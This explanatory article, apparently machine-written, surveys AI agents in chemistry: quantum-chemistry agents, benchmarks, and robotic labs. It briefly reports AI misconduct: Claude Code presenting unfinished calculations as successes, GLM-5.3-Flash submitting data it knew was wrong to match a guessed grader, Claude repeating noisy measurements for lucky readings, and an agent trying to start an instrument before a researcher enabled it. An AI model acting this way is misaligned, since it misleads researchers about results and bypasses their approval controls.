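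The agent's first transition state for methyl isocyanide had two imaginary frequencies, so the energy fell in two directions and an easier path had to exist nearby. The agent removed the unwanted frequency and got a three-membered ring in which the methyl group is partway from nitrogen to carbon. The downhill paths from this structure led to methyl isocyanide and acetonitrile. Checking these paths matters because a structure with one imaginary frequency can be a transition state for a different reaction.

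All these checks use the same approximate energies, so they can't detect a barrier height that the functional got wrong. They can also pass for the wrong species. Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *Crucible* (2026) that a DFT calculation with the wrong spin multiplicity, a setting that depends on the number of unpaired electrons, can still converge and return a plausible energy.

### Why 1.36 kcal/mol matters

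Transition-state theory gives the rate constant of a reaction as

k = (k_B T/h) exp(−ΔG‡/RT)

where T is the absolute temperature, ΔG‡ is the barrier in free energy (which includes the effects of heat and entropy), and k_B, h and R are physical constants. If the calculated barrier is too high by δ, the predicted rate is too low by a factor of exp(δ/RT). This factor equals 10 when

δ = RT ln 10 = 0.001987 × 298 × 2.303 = 1.36 kcal/mol.

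At 298 K, for example, half of a substance reacts in about 25 minutes if the barrier is 22 kcal/mol, but in over four hours if it is 23.36 kcal/mol. The same arithmetic applies to the difference between two competing barriers. If a calculation predicts ten times as much of one product as the other, the true ratio could be 1:1 or 100:1 if that difference is off by 1.36 kcal/mol.

Chemists call an error of up to 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy", but even an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction barrier can change the predicted rate fivefold. On standard sets of small gas-phase reactions, the popular functional B3LYP underestimates barriers by roughly 4 kcal/mol on average, which makes predicted rates nearly a thousand times too high. The best functionals are typically within 1 or 2 kcal/mol. When two competing transition states are similar, their errors often partly cancel, so predicted product ratios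 can be more accurate than predicted rates.

The methyl isocyanide calculation did well by this standard. The agent compared its enthalpy barrier of 37.5 kcal/mol with a measured activation energy of 38.2 ± 0.5. Adding RT, about 0.6 at room temperature, converts the enthalpy barrier to an activation energy of 38.1. But the molecule has only six atoms, the reaction takes place in the gas phase, and the user specified the methods. The agent's plan had already quoted the experimental value, so this wasn't a blind prediction.

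Reaction barriers are hard to calculate because they are small differences between large total energies. In one task set by Liu and colleagues, hydroxide (OH⁻) attacks fluoromethane (CH₃F). DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained the energies for this reaction in hartrees (one hartree is 627.5 kcal/mol).

```
transition state     -215.23585
hydroxide             -75.65767
fluoromethane        -139.55791

barrier = -215.23585 + 75.65767 + 139.55791
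        = -0.02027 hartree, or about -12.7 kcal/mol
```

The total energy of the transition state is about −135,000 kcal/mol, so an error of 1.36 kcal/mol is one part in 100,000. The barrier can be negative here because the ion and the molecule attract each other before they react, but the reference value is −2.7 kcal/mol. The agent had used CCSD(T) with a basis set that lacks diffuse functions, which describe electrons far from the nuclei and are important for negative ions. All three calculations finished normally, yet an error of 10 kcal/mol changes a rate at 298 K by a factor of about 20 million. The agent recognised the weakness of the basis set only after it had used its remaining computing time.

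### Solvent, molecular shapes and side reactions

Most syntheses take place in a solvent, which can greatly change the result. Acetylacetone switches between a keto and an enol form, and in water about 15 per cent of it is enol. El Agente Quntur calculated this balance in several ways.

| Treatment of the water | Free energy of enol minus keto (kcal/mol) | Enol |
|---|---|---|
| None (gas phase) | −3.91 | 99.9% |
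| CPCM, a uniform medium that responds to charge | −0.57 | 72% |
| At least ten water molecules, plus CPCM | +3.73 | 0.2% |
| SMD, which adds effects such as making room for the molecule | +0.62 | 26% |
| Experiment | +1.03 | 15% |

The agent ran SMD only after comparing the other three results with the experimental value, so the good agreement is weak evidence that it would have chosen the right model in advance. SMD is also not always the best choice. For the free energy of dissolving ethylene glycol dinitrate in water, Liu and colleagues give an experimental value of −5.73 kcal/mol. B3LYP with SMD gave between −0.5 and −1.3, while a method that needs much less computation, used with another solvent model, gave −5.54. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly chose −5.54 after making a rough estimate from the vapour pressure and solubility it recalled.

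Molecules can also twist about their single bonds into different shapes called conformers. Missing the most stable conformer of the reactant makes the calculated barrier too low, while missing that of the transition state makes it too high. When Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues asked for the conformers of serine, an amino acid, one of five runs missed the most stable one by about 1.6 kcal/mol. An error of that size in a barrier would change the calculated rate about fifteenfold. Four of the runs counted identical conformers more than once, which distorted the predicted proportions of the conformers.

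A low barrier shows that a reaction can happen, but another reaction may be faster. To predict that acetic anhydride will give aspirin, an agent would also have to calculate the barrier at the acid group, and it could still overlook a third reaction. Liu and colleagues report a similar oversight in a yield-prediction task, where GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison the palladium catalyst but dismissed the idea as "speculative". It predicted a yield of 80 per cent, and the measured yield was 0.5 per cent. Even a flawless calculation of the intended reaction alone would have missed such a problem.

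### How El Agente sets up and repairs calculations

The first version of the agent, El Agente Q, came from the University of Toronto. *El Agente* (Zou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests it on six university course exercises and two case studies, and reports an average task success of over 87 per cent. Its successor, Quntur, covers a much wider range of calculations using ORCA, a standard quantum-chemistry program.

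Quntur consists of 58 language-model agents in a hierarchy. The top agent plans the work and interprets the results. Others build molecular structures, write ORCA's input files, submit jobs to a computing cluster and extract numbers from the output. Agents that specialize in particular kinds of calculation consult the ORCA manual and the scientific literature before each input file is written.

Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues ran Quntur five times on each of 17 tasks. Members of the team graded every stage, from planning to the final report, and Quntur averaged 90.5 points out of 100. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, averaged 61.7 with the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) and access to ORCA, and used about four times as many tokens. Claude Code sometimes presented unfinished or wrongly defined calculations in its final answer as if they had succeeded. The team wrote no special chemistry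 instructions for it, so the comparison is clearer evidence for adding chemistry expertise than for Quntur's hierarchy.

When a calculation fails, Quntur reads the output, changes the input and tries again. One task was to rotate butadiene about its central bond and record the energy at each angle. In four of the five runs, the starting structure was at 180° but Quntur's ORCA input started the rotation at 0°. It found and corrected the mistake each time. It also restarts optimisations that run out of steps. When a supposedly stable structure has an imaginary frequency, Quntur can push the atoms along that vibration and optimise again. In one study it did this three times before it reached a true minimum.

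These repairs produce calculations that finish and pass the internal checks, but the answer can still be far off. In one task, Quntur calculated the pKa of acetic acid, a measure of how readily the acid gives up a proton. The experimental value is 4.76, and the five runs gave values from 8.48 to 13.02. One pKa unit corresponds to 1.36 kcal/mol at 298 K, so the errors were about 5 to 11 kcal/mol. The runs still scored 81 to 90 points because most of the points were for the procedure. The average of 90.5 therefore measures how well Quntur sets up and carries out calculations, and only partly how well it predicts experimental results.

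The grading also depended on a definition missing from the question. In a task on chloride attacking methyl chloride, two runs measured the barrier from the separated reactants and scored 53 and 57, but the graders wanted it measured from the loosely bound pair that forms first. In the similar task with hydroxide, Liu and colleagues define the barrier from the separated reactants. Both definitions are legitimate, but they give different numbers.

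Quntur had more trouble with reactions of metal complexes. To search for a transition state between two structures, the software needs every atom numbered the same way in both and the unreacting parts lined up in space. Quntur couldn't prepare such structures for a nickel and a platinum complex, so people supplied them. Even then, most of its transition-state results for the platinum complex were probably wrong. Their trend contradicted the published one. Quntur attributed this to a difference in methods, but different methods should have given the same trend.

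Robinson (Chemistry World, 2026) quotes Venkat Viswanathan, who leads the development of a similar agent called Dreams, as saying that a language model may be right 99 per cent of the time, but "in science, you can't have that 1%". If each step of a 20-step workflow had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, about 18 per cent of workflows would contain at least one error.

One response is to build the checks into the program. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses El Agente Gráfico, a later member of the El Agente family, which allows only certain sequences of steps and includes validation among them. Quntur's developers had instead removed fixed rules. Tidying every structure with a fast method first, for example, can destroy a transition state. Fixed sequences ensure that a check runs, but they are less suited to unusual problems.

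### What Crucible tests

Crucible Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in November 2026, has 1,078 tasks in molecular design, synthesis planning, laboratory procedures, reaction optimisation, simulation and the analysis of measurements. Agents work in isolated environments with 75 chemistry tools, and fixed programs grade their submissions. GLM-5.3 had the highest overall score of the 14 models tested, 0.545 out of 1. It scored 0.239 without tools. None of the 14 was a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the scores don't show what the strongest agents can do.

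Three groups of tasks involve quantum chemistry, with 5 to 30 minutes of computing time per task. The last two columns give the share of correct answers for two of the models.

| Quantity | Tasks | Reference | Allowed error | GLM-5.3 | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy differences | 70 | Accurate calculation | 1 kcal/mol | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Barriers | 35 | Accurate calculation | 2 kcal/mol | 77.1% | 82.9% |
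| Energies of dissolving in water, and pKa values | 70 | Experiment | 1 kcal/mol or 1 pKa unit | 80.0% | 41.4% |

Gemma-4-31B was better at reproducing accurate calculations, but GLM-5.3 was almost twice as likely to match experiment. The tasks in the last row allow any method, including estimates from remembered data, so GLM-5.3's lead there may not come from better quantum chemistry. The barrier tasks also supply the structures, including the transition state, so they don't test the search that Quntur failed at. An error of 2 kcal/mol counts as correct, but it can change the calculated rate by a factor of 29 at 298 K.

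About 78 per cent of the failures in simulation were numerical answers outside the allowed error. Some of these answers were based on little or no calculation. MiMo-V2.6-Flash started with a method that needed a lot of computing time, ran out of time before it had calculated any energies, and submitted a guess of +7.0 kcal/mol where the reference was −4.8. GLM-5.3-Flash avoided this on a barrier task by first running and timing a faster version of the calculation, and came within 0.7 kcal/mol of the reference.

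Agents also ignored their own checks. In a task that didn't involve quantum chemistry, GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein in a simulation. It found that the stored coordinates split the protein across the edge of the simulated box, and it produced a corrected file in which the movement never exceeded 0.23 nanometres. It then guessed that the grader's reference came from the uncorrected data and submitted the uncorrected version, in which the movement reached 2.27 nanometres. The reference matched the corrected version, so the answer scored zero.

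## Laboratory measurement as the check on a synthesis

A laboratory experiment can show whether a reaction works, which neither route-planning software nor a quantum-chemical calculation can do. But when an AI agent runs the experiment through code, it usually receives the result as a number in a file. Faults in the robot, the sample, the instrument or the analysis software can change that number without causing an error message.

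### From code to claim

Suppose an agent writes a script for making aspirin and then reports an 80 per cent yield. That claim depends on five links, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The script runs | It calls a command that the robot doesn't have |
| The robot does what the script says | The pipette draws air instead of liquid |
| The reaction occurs | The acetyl group attaches to the acid instead of the ring's OH |
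| The instrument records a signal | The sample is too concentrated for the detector |
| Software interprets the signal | It assigns a by-product's peak to aspirin |

A script that finishes without errors does not show that the robot delivered the requested amounts. Confirming that takes a sensor, such as a balance under the vial. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues (July 2026) compared requested with delivered amounts in 912 robotic experiments at the University of Liverpool. Of 4,526 liquid additions, 99.6 per cent were within 0.125 mL of the request, half the smallest step the recipes allowed. Powders were much harder to dispense. Only 54 per cent of 143 powder additions were within half a step (0.1 mg), and 28 per cent were off by a full step or more, so those vials effectively held a different recipe from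 the one requested.

A robot can also carry out the wrong plan without error. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (2026) describes a planning tool that replaced the target's central ring system with a different one. The agent missed the substitution, and making the real target took five steps instead of the predicted two.

### What a mass spectrum can identify

A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge and measures each ion's mass-to-charge ratio. With an added proton, aspirin and the mixed anhydride with the misplaced acetyl group both appear at 181.05. They are isomers, compounds with the same formula but different structures, so measuring the mass more precisely cannot tell them apart.

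Breaking up the ions gives more information, since isomers may produce different fragments. But some isomers have nearly identical fragment patterns, such as the three xylenes, which differ only in the positions of two methyl groups on a benzene ring. Chemists therefore often send the mixture through a chromatograph first, where a column holds back some compounds longer than others. Isomers often emerge at different times, and chemists usually determine which time belongs to which compound by running an authentic standard, a sample whose identity is already established.

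Software has interpreted mass spectra for decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures by combining spectra with chemists' knowledge. That knowledge can rule out many candidates, but if two remaining isomers give the same spectrum, only another measurement can distinguish them.

### Coscientist's first reactions

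Robots that choose their own experiments are older than language models. King traces them to Adam, a machine that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, which used a general-purpose model, GPT-4, as its planner. GPT-4 worked by issuing four commands.

| Command | What happens |
|---|---|
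| GOOGLE | A second model searches the web and returns an answer |
| DOCUMENTATION | Software finds the relevant parts of an instrument's manual |
| PYTHON | An isolated environment runs a calculation |
| EXPERIMENT | An instrument runs the code, or a person receives a written procedure |

In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two palladium-catalysed reactions with a liquid-handling robot. Both reactions join an organic halide to another compound, which is a boronic acid in a Suzuki coupling and an alkyne in a Sonogashira coupling. The robot had a plate of stock solutions containing a boronic acid, an alkyne, several halides, two catalysts and two bases. Coscientist looked up typical conditions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program.

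The reactions needed a heater-shaker that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, and Coscientist's first program used the wrong name for one of the device's commands. Coscientist then consulted the manual and corrected the program, which ran successfully. Agents working with Lean follow the same cycle of running code, reading the error and revising, but here a successful run doesn't show whether the chemistry worked.

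Boiko and colleagues analysed both reaction mixtures by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. The Suzuki mixture gave a signal at 9.53 minutes whose mass spectrum matched that of biphenyl, the expected product. The Sonogashira mixture gave a signal at 12.92 minutes that matched diphenylacetylene. They also compared both mixtures with pure standards, because molecular mass alone cannot distinguish diphenylacetylene from anthracene or phenanthrene, which have the same formula, C₁₄H₁₀.

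Comparison with a standard can identify the product as biphenyl, but it doesn't show how the biphenyl formed. Two molecules of phenylboronic acid can couple with each other, a common side reaction that also gives biphenyl. A control run of the same mixture without the halide would help show how much of the product comes from this side reaction.

People moved the plates by hand, but they didn't choose the reagents or conditions. In a separate test, Coscientist had to work out from absorption measurements which wells held red, yellow and blue dye, and it succeeded only after being prompted to think about how colours absorb light. It also wrote a program for a commercial cloud laboratory to analyse a caffeine sample. The program ran successfully, but the results showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample.

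### ChemCrow and its two kinds of judge

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a system developed at about the same time that gave GPT-4 a set of specialist chemistry tools. ChemCrow planned syntheses of an insect repellent and three organic catalysts, and IBM's robotic platform carried them out. The platform first checked each procedure for faults such as too little solvent, and ChemCrow revised the procedure until it passed. In another task, ChemCrow helped design a new light-absorbing molecule with a target wavelength of 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule and measured its absorption at 336 nanometres, so the prediction was off by 33.

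The team also compared ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 without tools. Human chemists generally preferred ChemCrow's, mainly because the chemistry was more accurate. A GPT-4 judge tended to favour GPT-4's, which were fluent and looked complete even when the chemistry was wrong. Models have improved since then, and the audit of ReTRACE's routes agreed closely with a chemist. Still, ChemCrow's result is a good reason to compare any model used as a judge with experts before relying on it.

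### How A-Lab identified its products

Computers now predict new inorganic materials much faster than chemists make them. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Stiles and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the difficulty of designing reactions that reliably produce a new material. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was an attempt to close it. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets (71 per cent) in 17 days.

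A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles θ, where nλ = 2d sin θ. Here λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing between layers of atoms and n is a whole number. The angles and heights of the resulting peaks form a pattern characteristic of the structure. A powder containing several compounds produces several overlapping patterns.

A-Lab's software identified the compounds in each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern in two stages. A neural network first proposed which compounds were present. Automated Rietveld refinement then adjusted the details of their structures and their proportions until a calculated pattern fitted the measured one. A run counted as a success if the target made up most of the product. Nobody had made the targets before, so they had no measured patterns, and the software used patterns simulated from predicted structures instead.

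Leeman and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), re-examined A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found the automatic refinement unreliable. They also judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assigned each element its own position.

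A simplified example shows why diffraction can confuse the two. In a row of atoms that alternates A, B, A, B, the pattern repeats every two atoms. If A and B are mixed at random, the average pattern repeats every atom. The ordered row therefore gives an extra peak, whose intensity relative to the main peak is

((f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B))²

where f measures how strongly an atom scatters X-rays and is roughly its number of electrons. For magnesium (12 electrons) and zinc (30), the ratio is about 18 per cent. The extra peak should then be easy to see, and its absence is evidence against the ordered compound. For manganese (25) and iron (26), the ratio is only 0.04 per cent, so the peak would probably disappear in the noise and the two structures would look the same. Neutron diffraction could separate them, because manganese and iron scatter neutrons very differently.

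Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and accepted that a person could do a better refinement. That is a fair defence of the robotics, since nobody disputed that the robots had mixed and heated the powders. But the headline result was a count of new compounds, which depended on the interpretation of the diffraction data. It also depended on a search of earlier work, because even a perfect diffraction pattern cannot show that a compound is new.

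### Detector limits and missing readings

The Liverpool study had a fault that the optimiser couldn't detect. The goal was to produce as much hydrogen as possible from a liquid mixture under simulated sunlight. Each recipe drew on 25 ingredients, including light-absorbing particles, a platinum salt and detergents. GPT-5.1 proposed 16 recipes at a time, a mobile robot carried the vials between stations, and a gas chromatograph measured the hydrogen.

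During the first 320 experiments, the best recipes made more hydrogen than the detector could measure properly. The hydrogen peak on the chromatogram split in two, which a chemist can recognise as a sign of saturation, but the model received only the area under the peak. Saturation is especially harmful in a search because it makes the best candidates hard to tell apart and affects only them. The team cut the exposure to light from 60 minutes to 15 and remeasured promising recipes in the next three batches.

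The chemists, unlike the model, could also see the mixture change when they added the detergent SDS, which had greatly increased hydrogen production. Later measurements showed clumps of about eight micrometres where the particles had mostly been tens of nanometres across. This observation led the chemists to try two related detergents, and both worked at least as well.

Müller and colleagues had a different problem with La Agente Óptima, an agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment, balancing options with high predicted values against those with uncertain outcomes. The task was to mix ethanol and SDS so that a droplet met a surface at 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible result.

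The first failure occurred when the optimiser requested 60 per cent ethanol, which the robot couldn't make from its stock solutions. The optimiser received 180° as the result and kept its next eight suggestions below 20 per cent. Two later mixtures with 30 to 36 per cent ethanol also received 180°, although they were close to the best results so far. The robot had made both correctly, but the image software had failed to find the droplet's outline. The experimentalist traced this to a lamp that had shifted slightly.

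Nobody told the agent about the lamp during the campaign, but when it reviewed the results, it recognised that failed measurements were missing data rather than bad results. It proposed starting again from the 18 valid observations, retrying failures up to twice and leaving out any that still gave no angle. The best angle in the campaign was 67.8°, compared with 71.4° at the start. The agent concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65° and recommended changing them.

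A recorded zero can also be real. In a second campaign, the agent optimised a reaction that adds a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the platform marked the analysis as valid. When an operator asked the agent to investigate, it retrieved the raw nuclear magnetic resonance data, confirmed that the instrument had completed its 32 scans, and estimated the noise level. The data had no peak where the product should have appeared, but a strong signal from another fluorine compound showed that the instrument could detect fluorine in that sample.

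### Standards and controls in an agent-run screen

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that measured reactions but didn't set them up. To join two molecules of p-toluidine into a dye, people prepared 24 mixtures, using six oxidants in four amounts each. They also prepared four controls. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5, chose the order of measurement, ran liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, and interpreted the results.

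The analysis found an ion of mass 211, as expected for the protonated dye. The retention time, absorption spectrum, isotope pattern and controls supported the assignment, and three organic chemists agreed with it. The team then made an authentic sample of the dye, which gave the same chromatographic and mass-spectral results. This is the strongest identification in any of these agent-run experiments because it doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation of the spectrum.

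The isotope pattern also exposed an impurity. About 1.1 per cent of carbon atoms are the heavier isotope carbon-13, so a 14-carbon ion should have a second peak, one mass unit higher, about 15 per cent as tall as the first. In the weakest reactions the ratio didn't fit 14 carbons, which meant another compound was leaving the column at the same time, so the agent reported the product amounts for those reactions as upper limits.

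Measuring only how much starting material had disappeared would have been a misleading check, because mixtures containing hypochlorite used up nearly all of it but made far less dye than those containing potassium permanganate. The best permanganate well gave at least 12 times as much product signal as the best well with any other oxidant. The next three oxidant systems differed from one another by about as much as the 13 per cent measurement uncertainty, so the team didn't rank them. Each condition was tested in only one well, so the results don't show how much a repeat reaction would vary.

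Two of the 28 wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failures to transfer the sample. The control software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including an attempt to start a measurement before a researcher had enabled it. The software checked permission, the approved method and the instrument's availability, but not whether an experiment was chemically dangerous. The team also raised the limit on measurements from 20 to 30 outside the approval system, by editing the record directly.

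### Noise, repeats and lucky readings

King argues that science suits AI partly because the physical world doesn't set out to deceive an experimenter. Random noise can still mislead a search that keeps its best result, and an agent can learn to exploit the noise. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this in a colour-mixing experiment, reported in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*. A robot combined red, yellow and blue dyes with water, and a plate reader measured how strongly each mixture absorbed light at three wavelengths. The aim was to reproduce the readings of a hidden target mixture within 48 attempts. The table shows how many attempts each method needed.

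| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match | 11 |

Each entry comes from a single run. Bayesian optimisation's first 12 attempts were random mixtures, while Claude began with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids. Claude matched two of the targets before Bayesian optimisation had finished its random phase, so some of Claude's advantage may come from a better starting plan. On target 2, Bayesian optimisation took longer but ended with about half Claude's error.

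In every campaign, Claude eventually concluded that the remaining error was mostly noise. It then repeated nearly identical mixtures to try to get a lucky reading, and in one campaign it ran simulations to find the best way to do this. Most of this repetition came after Claude had matched the targets, so it hardly affects the table. But, as with AlphaEvolve's probe scores, keeping the best of several noisy readings makes the final errors look smaller than they are.

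The three readings also don't uniquely identify the mixture. For target 2, the two methods reached similar readings with mixtures of visibly different colours. Measuring more wavelengths would distinguish these mixtures, just as a chromatograph can separate isomers, which have the same mass.

In Liverpool, Yeow and colleagues compared chemists with a model. Both used the same 23 batches of earlier results, and each then had ten batches of 16 experiments. To guard against lucky readings, the team made the best recipe from each campaign 15 more times.

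| Source of the recipe | Average hydrogen (µmol per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first campaign | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second campaign | 103 | 15 |

Fresh repeats remove the bias from choosing a recipe for its high score. The chemists' recipe was clearly better than the one from the second campaign. Its lead over the first campaign's recipe is less certain, since two equally good recipes would differ by at least this much in about 8 per cent of such tests. The repeats measure only these recipes, so they don't show how often another team of chemists would beat another run of the model.

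### Agents, chemists and Bayesian optimisation

The chemists in Liverpool did better partly because they explored more widely, trying 88 different recipes while the model tried 75 and 64 in its two campaigns. GPT-5.1 also made mistakes that caused no error in the robot's program. It treated the whole mass of the platinum salt as platinum, although platinum is only about 40 per cent of it, and so used less platinum than planned throughout. After its analysis tool failed, it submitted a batch identical to the previous one. In a late batch of the first campaign, it returned to the best recipe for 60 minutes of light, which contained less than half as much platinum solution as the best recipe for 15 minutes.

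Müller and colleagues estimated that the model spent about one hour reasoning, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the chemists. The batch size may also have hurt the model's performance. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (2026) found that models working alone did best when they chose one experiment at a time, and in Liverpool GPT-5.1 had to choose 16 before seeing any of their results.

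La Agente Óptima worked one experiment at a time and left most of the choices to Bayesian optimisation. In the trifluoromethyl reaction, it raised the yield from 30.0 per cent, the best of its six starting experiments, to 58.8 per cent after 23. A human-directed campaign on the same equipment reached 63.9 per cent with the same materials budget and 70.9 per cent after 50 experiments. The agent's campaign cost 13 per cent less overall, including $110 for the language model, and used 39 per cent as much starting material. As in Liverpool, a single campaign on each side can't show how typical the difference is.

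A good result from a closed loop also doesn't prove that the agent learned from its measurements. Boiko and colleagues had GPT-4 choose reaction conditions from published data, with up to 20 attempts, and it found better yields than Bayesian optimisation. They couldn't tell whether the data had been in GPT-4's training set. Müller and colleagues cite a later study that tested for prior knowledge by shuffling the measured results before giving them to an agent. The agent did about as well as before, so it must have relied mainly on prior knowledge. Adding a separate step that selected experiments from the data restored the benefit of the measurements.
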